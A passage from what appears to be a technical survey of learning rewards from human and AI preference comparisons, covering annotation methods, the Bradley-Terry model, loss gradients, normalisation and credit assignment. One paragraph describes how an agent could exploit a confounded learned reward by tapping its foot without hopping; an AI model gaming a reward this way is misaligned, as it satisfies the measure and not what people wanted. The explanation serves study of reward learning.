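where ψ is the slider position, from −1 to 1, and β is the difference in reward at which this person would push the slider all the way. An equation narrows down the reward function far more than an inequality does, although at either end of the slider the answer is again only an inequality.

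Each participant answered ten questions per method. The reward learned from the slider predicted their answers to ten further slider questions significantly better than the reward learned from a three-way choice of left, right or "about equal". But participants did not rate the robot behaviour produced by the two methods significantly differently in either experiment, one with 18 people and the other with 14. The task may have been too simple to show a difference, since learning from the three-way choice already achieved 97% of the best possible reward in simulation. Participants also found the three-way choice slightly easier and no less expressive.

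An annotator can also say why one clip is better. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared routes driven by a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Each stored record contains the two clips, the preference and the list of reasons. The network learns to predict both the preference and the reasons from a total of 350 queries, and its reward is added to a hand-written one.

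Adding annotators' reasons to plain preference training helped. At one setting, the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67% to 73%, and in blind comparisons three raters chose the robot's route 65% of the time, up from 33%. But penalising rewards that were large or that jumped from step to step did at least as well, with 75% and 68%, and required no extra work from the annotator. At another setting, the penalty alone gave 82% success, compared with 73% for the penalty and reasons together. Much of the benefit of reasons may therefore have come from a steadier reward rather than from information about what people wanted.

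### Response time

People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes response times as essentially free to collect. But some people answer faster than others, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons separately, from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model so that the reward difference between the two options tends to be larger in the faster comparisons. Because the method uses only the order of the times, it is less sensitive to a few extreme values.

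When response times were simulated, *ResponseRank* matched standard training using 61–83% of the data. Real response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues took them from MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons between texts, and the resulting reward models performed poorly. The annotators also filled in categories and written justifications, which may have hidden any link between response speed and preference strength.

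Other signs of preference strength did better on the same data. Four people had compared each pair of texts, and using their level of agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using the annotators' own ratings of each preference as slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Measuring agreement, however, requires several answers per pair.

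Kaufmann and colleagues also tried simulated robots, but there they took the strength of each preference from the true reward, not from human response times. The benefit of timing people as they compare clips is therefore still unproven. It may be hard to show, because the time includes watching the clips and working out what is happening, so a slow answer can come from a confusing scene as well as from a weak preference.

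### Rankings and groups

If the annotator prefers clip A to clip B and clip B to clip C, then A should also beat C, and this can be inferred without asking. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this to build a ranked list, in which each new clip takes several comparisons to place. For example, the annotator could compare each new clip with the middle clip in the list, then with the middle clip of the half where it belongs, and so on. Ranking 100 clips this way takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 ordered pairs, or more than eight per answer.

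A ranked list offers less variety, because the same 573 answers would cover 1,146 different clips instead of 100 if each answer compared a separate pair. One wrong answer can also put a clip in the wrong half of the list and reverse many of the pairs derived from it. Building several short lists instead of one long one can limit the loss of variety.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people compare whole groups of clips. Their software arranges similar behaviours in a tree, and the annotator picks two groups and says which is closer to the goal. The software then draws as many pairs between the groups as the larger group has clips, so that every clip appears at least once. Using every possible pair between the groups often left the agent stuck with mediocre behaviour.

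In an evaluation with experts, people produced 86.7% more preferences by comparing groups than by comparing single pairs. The researchers also taught Hopper a double backflip with 1,032 preferences, collected in 34 minutes. In simulations on six tasks, the final reward was on average 69% higher than with single pairs. That figure is probably optimistic for human users, because the simulated user knew the true reward of every group and used it to choose which groups to compare. An earlier system, *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), reported a smaller advantage of 17.8% for group comparison in tests with people.

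### AI models as annotators

The annotator can also be a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Ni and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a description of the task, pictures of the start and the goal, and two video clips, and asked which clip was better. This is cheap, averaging $0.37 in fees for a complete training run, but someone has to put the goal into words or pictures.

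Ni and colleagues checked the labels on ten manipulation tasks, counting a label as correct if it favoured the clip that showed more progress on the task.

| Input | Correct | Wrong | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Single images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |

Video mainly increased how often the model stated a preference. The preferences it stated were correct 77% of the time with video and 73% with single images.

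On the seven tasks that Ni and colleagues scored by success rate, agents trained on a reward model fitted only to these video labels succeeded 42% of the time on average. The vision-language model also estimated how important each frame was, which eases credit assignment, and adding those estimates raised the average to 59%. The full system reached 99%, but that figure doesn't measure what comparisons alone can do, because the system also included a reward function that a language model wrote as code. The labels helped to select that code as well as to train the reward model.

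A model acting as the annotator doesn't get tired, so it could rank several options at once, which a person would find hard. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five still frames from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task. They fitted the reward model by treating each ranking as a series of choices, first of the best frame, then of the best of those left, and so on. A ranking of five frames implies ten ordered pairs, but the agents did not reliably learn more from it. The table gives average success rates over five runs, with the same number of questions in each row.

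| Frames per question | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |

Rankings look useful for closing the door and harmful for opening the drawer, and the best number of frames differs between tasks. With only five runs and standard errors of up to 20 points, most of these differences could be chance. The choice of model had a clearer effect. In preliminary tests on another task, the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct produced no successful policies. Even the larger models were sensitive to the camera angle and had trouble with scenes involving grasping.

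Wang and colleagues warn that AI-generated labels can be inconsistent and can differ from what people want. Researchers commonly limit the effect of these errors in two ways. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a training loss that tolerates wrong labels better than the standard one. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) describes a method that starts with cheap automatic labels and sends selected pairs to a more reliable annotator.

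## The assumption that links preferences to a hidden reward

A recorded comparison contains two clips and a preference, but no rewards. To infer a reward from it, the learner needs an assumption about how the annotator's choices depend on the true reward r. Christiano and colleagues state this assumption as a definition. Preferences are "generated by" r if the annotator prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² whenever

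r(o₀¹, a₀¹) + … + r(oₖ₋₁¹, aₖ₋₁¹) > r(o₀², a₀²) + … + r(oₖ₋₁², aₖ₋₁²)

The superscript shows which clip a step belongs to. Each side is the partial return of one clip, which is the sum of the rewards over its steps. Suppose r assigns rewards of 1, 0 and 2 to the three steps of one clip, and 1, 1 and 0 to the three steps of another. The partial returns are 3 and 2, so the annotator must prefer the first clip.

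The definition also lets researchers test the method. If they know the r behind the preferences, they can measure how much reward the trained agent collects under r. Otherwise, a person has to judge whether the behaviour fits a goal stated in words.

The condition requires the annotator to prefer the clip with the larger partial return, but it doesn't constrain preferences when the returns are equal. Read literally, this means a reward of 0 for every step can generate any preferences, because the returns are then always equal. The survey by Wirth and colleagues has a stricter version, in which the annotator prefers one trajectory to another if and only if the first has a higher score. Equal scores then mean no preference, which matches how the 2017 experiments recorded ties.

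### What the definition requires of the annotator

The assumption implies that an annotator's preferences can't form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then A's partial return would have to exceed itself. The Hopper guide's rule about rough ties can produce such a cycle even with one careful contractor. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) cite psychological studies in which individuals' choices were cyclic, and argue that cycles are likely when many people's answers go into one dataset. For example, suppose three contractors rank three clips as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each contractor is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

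A clip's total reward must also be the sum of the rewards for its steps, so a step's reward can't depend on the steps around it. Suppose an annotator prefers a hop followed by a landing to a stumble followed by the same landing. The landing adds the same amount to both sums, so r must be higher for the hop than for the stumble. The annotator must then prefer the hop in every pair of clips that differ only in this step, including pairs that end in a fall.

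The agent depends heavily on this requirement because it maximises reward over trajectories much longer than the one- or two-second clips that people judge. The sum of r over a long trajectory reflects what the person would want only if the steps also contribute separately over that longer period.

Addition also ignores order, so a clip with rewards 0, 0 and 3 ties with one with rewards 3, 0 and 0. Assmus and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to reach a goal. Its distance from the goal might be 3, then 2, then 1 in one clip, and 1, then 2, then 3 in another. Any reward that depends only on distance gives these clips the same partial return, but a person would probably prefer the one where the agent approaches the goal. If the observations include velocity, r can break the tie by rewarding movement towards the goal instead of closeness to it.

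Finally, the assumption requires that nothing before or after the clip affects the annotator's choice. Assmus and colleagues relax this requirement by including the annotator's guess about what comes next. Knox and colleagues replace partial return with regret. Only experiments with people can show which model fits better.

### Whole-clip judgements that a sum can express

Some judgements about a clip as a whole still fit a sum of rewards. One example is the Reacher guide's preference for a steady intermediate distance from the target. If d is that distance, and two-step clips have distances of (1, 1) and (0, 2), a reward of −d² fits the guide because it gives the steady clip the higher total. A reward of −d gives both clips the same total, and −√d gives the steady clip the lower total.

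| Reward per step | Partial return for (1, 1) | Partial return for (0, 2) | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −d | −2 | −2 | tie |
| −d² | −2 | −4 | steady |
| −√d | −2 | −1.41 | near, then far |

The steady clip wins if 2r(1) is greater than r(0) + r(2), which means that moving from distance 1 to distance 2 must lower the reward more than moving from 0 to 1. With −d², the drops are 3 and 1. A reward function can therefore express the guide's rule, which sounds like a preference for steadiness, without any information about neighbouring steps. The guide for Double-pendulum has a similar rule about being high for a while and low for a while.

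Christiano and colleagues describe the rewards of their robot benchmarks as linear functions of distances, positions and velocities. Under a reward that is linear in distance, the two Reacher clips tie. An annotator who followed the guide therefore expressed a slightly different goal from the one used to measure the agent's performance.

### Preferences that no per-step reward expresses

A sum of per-step rewards can't express a request to do something exactly once. Suppose each step of a two-step clip either completes a flip (F) or does not (N), and the annotator wants exactly one flip. FN and NF should then both beat FF and NN. But each pair of clips contains two F steps and two N steps, so each pair's partial returns add up to 2r(F) + 2r(N). The two good clips therefore can't both have higher partial returns than both bad ones. Longer clips don't help, because preferring one flip to none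 requires r(F) > r(N), while preferring one flip to two requires r(N) > r(F).

A Markov reward depends only on the current step and not on the history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can reproduce certain orderings of trajectories, even with discounting. In one example, an agent has the same two actions available in each of two states and should take a different action in each. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Another example is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

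Some of the inexpressible tasks are harmless. One example from Abel and colleagues requires a certain action in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, which leaves no reason to distinguish policies that differ only in an unreachable state. An annotator comparing clips would never see the difference either.

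Abel and colleagues also checked how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, usually in an environment with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that inexpressible tasks are not rare among random tasks, but people don't choose their goals at random, so it can't show how often a real goal is inexpressible.

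For a small environment, a computer can check whether any reward function expresses a particular task. Each comparison between trajectories becomes an inequality between two sums of unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard technique, then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues prove that this takes a manageable amount of computing for any finite environment. However, even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them.

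The usual fix is to give r more information. If each observation includes the number of flips so far in the clip, r can be 1 for the first flip, −1 for each later flip and 0 for every other step. A clip with one flip then totals 1, while clips with no flips or two flips total 0. The agent needs the same count during training, and somebody has to decide when to reset it, because the agent's trajectory is not divided into clips.

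Another option is a reward function that reads the history directly, such as the recurrent network that Christiano and colleagues suggest. Researchers have built several versions:

- *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) describes a way to learn a reward machine from preferences. A reward machine has a set of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur. For the flip task, three states would be enough: no flips, one flip, and more than one.
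- *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) adds a hidden state that changes as the annotator watches. It can represent a preference about the order of events, or the effect of earlier events on the annotator's mood.
- *Preference Transformer* (2023) has a network that reads the history and gives each step both a reward and an importance weight. The score of a clip is the weighted sum, so one critical moment can count for more than many routine ones.

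There is far more to learn when the reward depends on the history. With only two kinds of step, a 60-step clip has more than 10¹⁸ possible histories. Abel and colleagues therefore doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. Reward machines and networks avoid treating every history separately, but they require learning which parts of the history matter.

A reward function can't represent cyclic preferences, even if it reads the whole clip, because it gives each clip a single number and numbers can always be put in order. Swamy and colleagues therefore don't use a reward model. Their agent produces several trajectories, an annotator or a trained model compares them, and each trajectory's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If three options beat one another in a cycle, the solution is to choose each a third of the time, since no alternative beats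 that mixture more than half the time. In their tests with cyclic preferences pooled from simulated groups, an agent with a reward model always settled on one option instead.

Mixing is a sensible compromise when a cycle comes from groups that want different things. It is less justified when the cycle consists of near-ties, like the Hopper guide's, because choosing any one clip would probably be fine.

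### From firm choices to probabilities

The definition also assumes that the annotator never makes a mistake. Real annotators sometimes choose the clip with the lower partial return, especially when the two returns are close. A preference model allows for this by giving a probability for each choice.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the most common such model in 1952, as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

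pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A team with strength 3, for example, beats a team with strength 1 in three matches out of four. Partial returns can be negative, so they can't serve directly as strengths. Christiano and colleagues use the exponential of the partial return, which is always positive. With R¹ and R² for the partial returns of the two clips, the probability that the annotator prefers σ¹ is

P = exp(R¹) / (exp(R¹) + exp(R²))

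Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R¹) gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(R² − R¹))

This is the logistic function of the difference R¹ − R². It equals 0.5 when the partial returns are the same and approaches 1 as R¹ − R² grows. For the partial returns of 3 and 2 in the earlier example, exp(3) is about 20.09 and exp(2) about 7.39, so P = 20.09 / 27.48 = 0.731. The annotator should choose the better clip about 73% of the time.

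The same formula appears in psychology and economics as a case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule, which says that a person chooses among any number of options with probabilities proportional to each option's strength. Elo ratings in chess also use the formula, to calculate the expected result of a game from the difference between the players' ratings. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so a difference of 1 in partial return is equivalent to about 174 Elo points.

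The formula is still standard nine years after the 2017 experiments. Assmus and colleagues note that most work on learning from preferences assumes it, and Wang and colleagues' October 2026 method uses it with an unweighted sum of rewards.

The Bradley-Terry model makes more specific predictions than the rule that an annotator prefers the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, each 73.1% of the time, or with odds of about 2.72 to 1. Under the model, these odds multiply, so the annotator should prefer A to C with odds of 7.39 to 1, or 88.1% of the time. An annotator with perfectly consistent tastes might not follow this pattern.

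The size of the rewards now matters as well. Under the original definition, multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which clip is preferred, because the larger sum stays larger. In the Bradley-Terry model, the same multiplication turns partial returns of 3 and 2 into 30 and 20, and the probability of preferring the first clip rises from 0.731 to 0.99995. The scale of r therefore also describes how reliably the annotator chooses the better clip.

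The formula handles disagreement between people poorly. Swamy and colleagues describe a case in which half of the raters prefer one option and half prefer the other. The model is fitted to their pooled answers, so it gives the options equal scores, just as it would for a single rater with no preference. A small error in fitting then puts one option slightly ahead. An agent that maximises reward will choose that option almost every time, leaving half of the raters dissatisfied.

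### Allowing for random answers

In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become extremely rare when the difference between two clips is large. With a difference of 10, the annotator should choose the worse clip only about once in 22,000 comparisons. But a contractor who gets distracted or presses the wrong arrow key can do so on any pair, however obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, with each clip equally likely. The probability becomes

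P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

For partial returns of 3 and 2, this is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708.

| Difference in partial return | Bradley-Terry model | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.843 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 |

The correction is small for close pairs, but it greatly affects what the learner infers from clear ones. Suppose an annotator mistakenly prefers a fall to a good run in 5% of comparisons. The original formula can match that error rate only if the partial returns differ by about 2.9, where P reaches 0.95. A larger difference would make the mistakes too improbable, so the learned reward would understate how bad the fall is. With the error term, the model predicts a 5% error rate for very large differences, so the mistakes no longer force the learner to shrink the difference.

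The 10% error rate is assumed, not measured. Christiano and colleagues say the adjustment helped in early experiments, but they did not include it in their published tests of individual components. The error term also treats all mistakes as random, so it cannot correct for systematic errors, such as those that would arise if contractors consistently misunderstood the same kind of clip.

### Leaving out the discount

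The agent usually gives later rewards less weight, but the partial return in the 2017 formula weights every step equally. Christiano and colleagues note that this assumes the annotator doesn't care when things happen within a clip. If the formula used the agent's discount rate of 0.995, the last step of a 60-step robot clip would have 74% of the weight of the first.

Discounting can change which clip should win. Suppose one clip earns only 1 point, on its first step, and another earns only 1.2 points, on its sixtieth. Without discounting, the annotator should prefer the second clip. With a discount rate of 0.995 per step, the 1.2 points are worth only 0.89, so the annotator should prefer the first. If the learner assumes a different discount rate from the one the annotator uses, it will misinterpret such answers.

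Recent papers differ on whether to discount rewards. *OPRIDE* (2026) puts discounted sums into the Bradley-Terry formula, while Wang and colleagues leave the discount out. Christiano and colleagues consider it reasonable either to include a discount or to infer the annotator's own. Knox and colleagues suspect that learning works best when the learner uses the same discount as the annotator, but they call their advice speculative. They add that people don't usually discount by a constant factor per step, so a constant factor below 1 is hard to justify.

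A discount factor can only reduce the weight of later steps. If annotators pay extra attention to how a clip ends, as in the model by Assmus and colleagues, discounting the rewards inside the clip shifts the weights in the wrong direction. Over clips of one or two seconds, any error from weighting the steps wrongly is probably small compared with the noise in people's answers, but it would matter more for complete trajectories.

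### Judging clips by distance from a target

The hidden quantity behind a preference doesn't have to be a reward. In the model by Wilson and colleagues, it is the clip's distance from the expert's target policy. The distance between two runs is the sum, over all steps, of the differences between their states and between their actions. Because the target policy may act randomly, the model uses the expected distance, written here as d¹ for one clip and d² for the other. The probability that the expert prefers the first clip is

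P = Φ((d² − d¹) / s)

where s sets the amount of noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Wilson and colleagues set s to 1 in their experiments. A clip that is closer to the target by 1 then wins 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the same difference in the Bradley-Terry model.

The two models differ on behaviour that goes beyond the target. Suppose the target policy makes Hopper move at 1 metre per second. A Hopper that stands still and one that moves at 2 metres per second are equally far from that speed, so under the target model the expert should be indifferent between them if nothing else differs. If the reward is forward speed, the faster one is better. A target suits an expert who knows exactly how the task should look, but it can't represent a preference for as much of something as possible.

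A target policy lets the expert care about timing, because the model compares each step with what the target would do at that moment. But the distance is still a sum over steps, so unless the states record earlier flips, the distances of FN and NF add up to the same total as those of FF and NN, whatever the target policy. The distance therefore can't represent a preference for exactly one flip either.

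The model also needs a meaningful distance measure, which Wirth and colleagues note is hard to define in many domains and requires a lot of knowledge about the task. Wilson and colleagues used ordinary geometric distance, which works for a few positions and speeds but poorly for camera images, where a small movement can change thousands of pixels. Using a reward function avoids the need to choose a distance measure.

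## Fitting a neural network to the comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each answer when the rewards are known. In training a reward model, the answers are known instead, and the aim is to find rewards that make them likely. A neural network, r̂, replaces the unknown r. Its outputs over a clip add up to the clip's predicted partial return, R̂. Putting R̂¹ and R̂² into the Bradley-Terry formula gives P̂, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip. The network starts with random parameters, so its first predictions are useless.

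### The loss and its gradient

A loss is a number that measures how badly the predictions fit. Christiano and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which adds up one term for every stored comparison:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P̂ + μ₂ log(1 − P̂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two entries of μ, and log is the natural logarithm. If the annotator picked the first clip, μ is (1, 0) and only −log P̂ remains. Predicted partial returns of 3 and 2 give P̂ = 0.731, so the term is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first clip and 1.31 if they picked the second. Confident mistakes increase the loss far more, since a prediction of 0.99 adds 4.6 when it is wrong and 0.01 when it is right. For a tie, the term is lowest when P̂ is 0.5.

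To lower the loss, training needs its gradient, meaning how much the loss changes when each predicted reward changes. Take a comparison in which the annotator picked the first clip, and let D = R̂¹ − R̂². P̂ is the logistic function of D, so

loss = −log P̂ = log(1 + exp(−D))

and the derivative with respect to D is

−exp(−D) / (1 + exp(−D)) = −(1 − P̂)

D is the sum of the rewards in the first clip minus the sum of the rewards in the second. When the annotator prefers the first clip, the derivative of the loss is therefore −(1 − P̂) with respect to each reward in that clip and +(1 − P̂) with respect to each reward in the other. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes every reward in the preferred clip up in proportion to 1 − P̂ and every reward in the other clip down by the same amount. With P̂ = 0.731, the push is 0.269 per step. If the annotator had picked the second clip, the push would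 be 0.731 in the opposite direction. For any label, the push on each reward in the first clip is μ₁ − P̂, so a tie at P̂ = 0.731 gives a downward push of 0.231 on each of the first clip's rewards and an equal upward push on each of the second's.

The size of the push depends only on how unexpected the answer was, so a step that shows a perfect hop gets the same push as a step in the same clip where nothing happens.

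Assuming that 10% of answers are random changes the push to 0.9 × P̂ × (1 − P̂) / P̂′, where P̂′ is the prediction with the error term included. For the pair above, the push falls only slightly, from 0.269 to 0.250. But if the model rates the chosen clip 5 points below the other one, the push on each step falls from 0.99 to 0.11, so one wrong keypress on an obvious pair does much less damage.

These pushes apply to the network's outputs, but training can change those outputs only by adjusting parameters that all steps share. Raising the reward for one hop therefore also raises it for similar hops in clips that nobody has compared, so a few hundred comparisons can produce a reward for hours of behaviour.

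### How labels on clips produce rewards for steps

Suppose there are only three kinds of step (a hop, a landing and a fall) and three clips of two steps each:

- Clip A is a hop and a landing.
- Clip B is a fall and a landing.
- Clip C is a hop and a fall.

The annotator prefers A to B, A to C and C to B. If all predicted rewards start at 0, every P̂ and every push is 0.5.

| Answer | Hop | Landing | Fall |
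|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A beats C | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| C beats B | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The hop now has a reward of 1, the landing 0 and the fall −1, although the annotator never judged an individual step. Both A and B contain a landing, so comparing them pushes the landing's reward up and down equally. One of the other two answers raises it and the other lowers it. The partial returns are now 1 for A, 0 for C and −1 for B, which fits all three answers.

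In the next round the pushes are smaller, because the model now gives these answers a higher probability. The push is 0.12 for A against B and 0.27 for each of the other pairs, which moves the hop to 1.39 and the fall to −1.39. If the annotator never makes a mistake, the rewards keep spreading apart, more and more slowly but without limit. Mistakes limit the spread. If the annotator picks the better clip of a pair 73.1% of the time, the upward and downward pushes balance when the partial returns differ by 1.

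A kind of step that doesn't influence the annotator should appear about as often in preferred clips as in rejected ones, so the increases and decreases that training makes to its predicted reward should roughly cancel over many comparisons. The cancelling is only approximate because real clips have dozens of steps and hardly any two are identical.

They do not cancel if the step always occurs together with something the annotator cares about. Suppose a landing follows every hop in the data, and the annotator prefers a clip with a hop and a landing to a clip with two falls. The hop and the landing each gain 0.5. Every further comparison also changes them equally, so they end up with the same reward even if the annotator cares only about the hop. Rewards of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4 would fit the answers equally well, because only their sum affects the predictions. An agent trained on the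 equal split could tap its foot on the ground without hopping and collect half the reward each time. More comparisons of the same kind can't correct this, because the data must include clips in which one event happens without the other.

### The networks of 2017

For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a small network with two layers of 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, leaves the result unchanged if it is positive, and multiplies it by 0.01 if it is negative. With Hopper's 14 inputs, the network has 5,185 parameters. A less flexible model would have been enough for the robot benchmarks, whose rewards are at most quadratic functions of the observations, but the researchers wanted the same network to work for goals without a simple formula.

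The Atari network takes pixels as input. It begins with four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image so they can detect the same shape anywhere on the screen. Each layer has 16 filters, measuring 7 by 7 pixels in the first layer and 3 by 3 in the last. A layer of 64 units then combines the results, and a final unit outputs the reward.

With 700 answers and more than 5,000 parameters, a network could memorise the answers without finding a rule that works for new clips. The standard check is to hold back some of the data for validation and compare the loss on it with the loss on the training data. Christiano's group held back about 37% of the comparisons. They also added a penalty on large parameters and kept adjusting its strength so that the validation loss stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests memorising and calls for a stronger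 penalty, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong for the network to learn all it could. The Atari network also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one unit.

The reward model was an ensemble of three such networks. The researchers trained each one on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. The networks therefore made somewhat different errors, which partly cancel when their outputs are averaged. The researchers also used disagreement between the three to choose which clips to show the annotator.

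Each network's outputs have their own scale, so Christiano and colleagues normalised them before averaging. Otherwise, if one network's rewards ranged from −10 to 10 and the others' from −1 to 1, the average would mostly reflect the first.

Some later work dropped the ensemble. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a single convolutional network in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up that added human demonstrations. The network received observations but not actions. The researchers had found that using the ensemble's disagreement to pick clips worked no better than picking them at random and slowed training. They limited memorising in other ways, such as adding random noise to the input images.

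### Why the output must be normalised

The comparisons don't determine the average reward. If the two clips in a pair are equally long, adding 7 to the reward at every step raises both totals by the same amount and leaves P̂ unchanged. A constant shift does matter once the agent's runs can differ in length, and *Parenting* (2019) gives an example in which one makes an unsafe run score higher than a safe one. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards so that their mean was zero.

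The spread of the rewards does affect P̂, but it depends mostly on how consistent the annotator's answers are and how long the network has trained. It has little to do with how large a reward the agent's learning algorithm can handle. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy the same but can ruin the training. For example, the algorithm used for the robots gives the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so that it keeps exploring. If typical rewards were a thousandth of the intended size, the bonus could outweigh them and the agent would act almost at random. If they were a thousand times too large, the bonus would have no effect, and the agent might settle on the first behaviour that worked.

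*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) gives the learning rate (the size of each training step) as another example, since it should shrink in proportion as the rewards grow. Normalising the rewards avoids retuning such settings whenever the reward model changes. Christiano's group gave the rewards a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, where the smaller value let them keep the settings that worked with the real game score. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, which they found important for stable training, and recalculated the normalisation every 100,000 steps.

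### Dividing credit within a clip

Training pushes the predicted reward for every step in a clip equally, so the learned rewards can come out too even. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the learned rewards for a simulated robot arm closing a box. The standard model's rewards were almost flat within each clip, while the true reward varied a lot. On another task, pulling out a peg, the true reward was close to zero for more than 40% of steps, but the model gave most steps a middling reward.

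The equal push on every step within a clip seems to explain this better than Gao and colleagues' claim that the loss stops separating two clips once the preferred one is ahead. Their claim isn't quite right, because the push shrinks in proportion to 1 − P̂ but never reaches zero. Since the push is equal within a clip, the model can only distinguish steps that appear in enough different combinations, and with only 100 or 200 comparisons, few do.

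*PAWS* tests more directly how much this harms the agent. The method uses the same kind of loss to learn a score for how good each action is compared with the alternatives. It then adds up the scores over a clip and trains the agent to imitate all the actions in high-scoring clips, so it never relies on the score of a single step. With 500 comparisons, *PAWS* agents succeeded on 78% of attempts across ten robot-arm tasks. When the researchers used the individual scores instead, success fell to between 63% and 67%, depending on the type of network. They also trained the scores on 64-step clips and then added them up over shorter stretches. Success fell steadily, from 78% at 64 steps to 64% at 8 steps.

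However, the data suited *PAWS*, which gives every action in a clip the same weight. Each clip came from a single policy that was consistently good, bad or in between, so a judgement on the whole clip was a fair judgement on most of its actions. The method's developers expect it to do worse on clips that mix good and bad actions.

*Preference Transformer* uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to estimate how much each step matters. A transformer learns how much each position in a sequence should draw on the others. The reward for a step, r̂ₜ, depends on the clip up to that point, while its weight, wₜ, depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1. Because the clip's score is a weighted sum, the push on a step's reward becomes wₜ × (1 − P̂). With P̂ = 0.731, a decisive step with a weight of 0.5 gets a push of 0.13, and a routine step with a weight of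 0.01 gets 0.003. The weights are used only to fit the reward model, and the agent then trains on r̂ₜ alone.

The developers tested this network against two others, using human comparisons they had supplied themselves. One scores each step separately, and the other reads the history but weights all steps equally. The table shows success rates for the robot arm and, for the other tasks, scores on a scale where 100 is expert level.

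| Task | True reward | Separate steps | History, equal weights | *Preference Transformer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

In the mazes, reading the history without the weights helped little, which suggests that the weights matter, although the two networks also differ in design. The weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal in one maze clip and when it flipped over in another. The method also taught Hopper a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A per-step reward failed to do this, which fits the earlier argument that such a reward can't count flips.

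Later tests by other groups were less favourable to *Preference Transformer*. On the eight robot-arm tasks that Gao and colleagues used, it succeeded 34% of the time on average with 100 comparisons, while the standard per-step model succeeded 45% of the time. In the *PAWS* experiments with 500 comparisons, *Preference Transformer* was slightly ahead of a per-step method, by 73.5% to 70.7%. A network that learns both the rewards and the weights from the same answers probably needs more answers than one that learns only the rewards.

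Gao and colleagues therefore take the weights from one expert demonstration instead, giving more weight to steps that resemble something the expert did. With 100 comparisons, average success rose from 45% to 62%, and success at closing the box rose from 2% to 47%. With 200 human comparisons, the method closed the box 56% of the time, against 19% for *Preference Transformer*. But it needs somebody who can demonstrate the task, which rules out many of the tasks that comparisons were meant for. The weighting also favours good steps over mistakes. If a clip is bad because the robot dropped the box, the drop looks nothing like the demonstration, so it gets little weight even though it decided the comparison.

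*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a way to weight steps without a demonstration. A separate transformer learns to predict the next state, and the steps it relies on most get the most credit. This assumes that the steps that shape what happens next are the ones people care about, which is plausible when people are judging collisions but less so when they are judging style.

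### Labels that conflict

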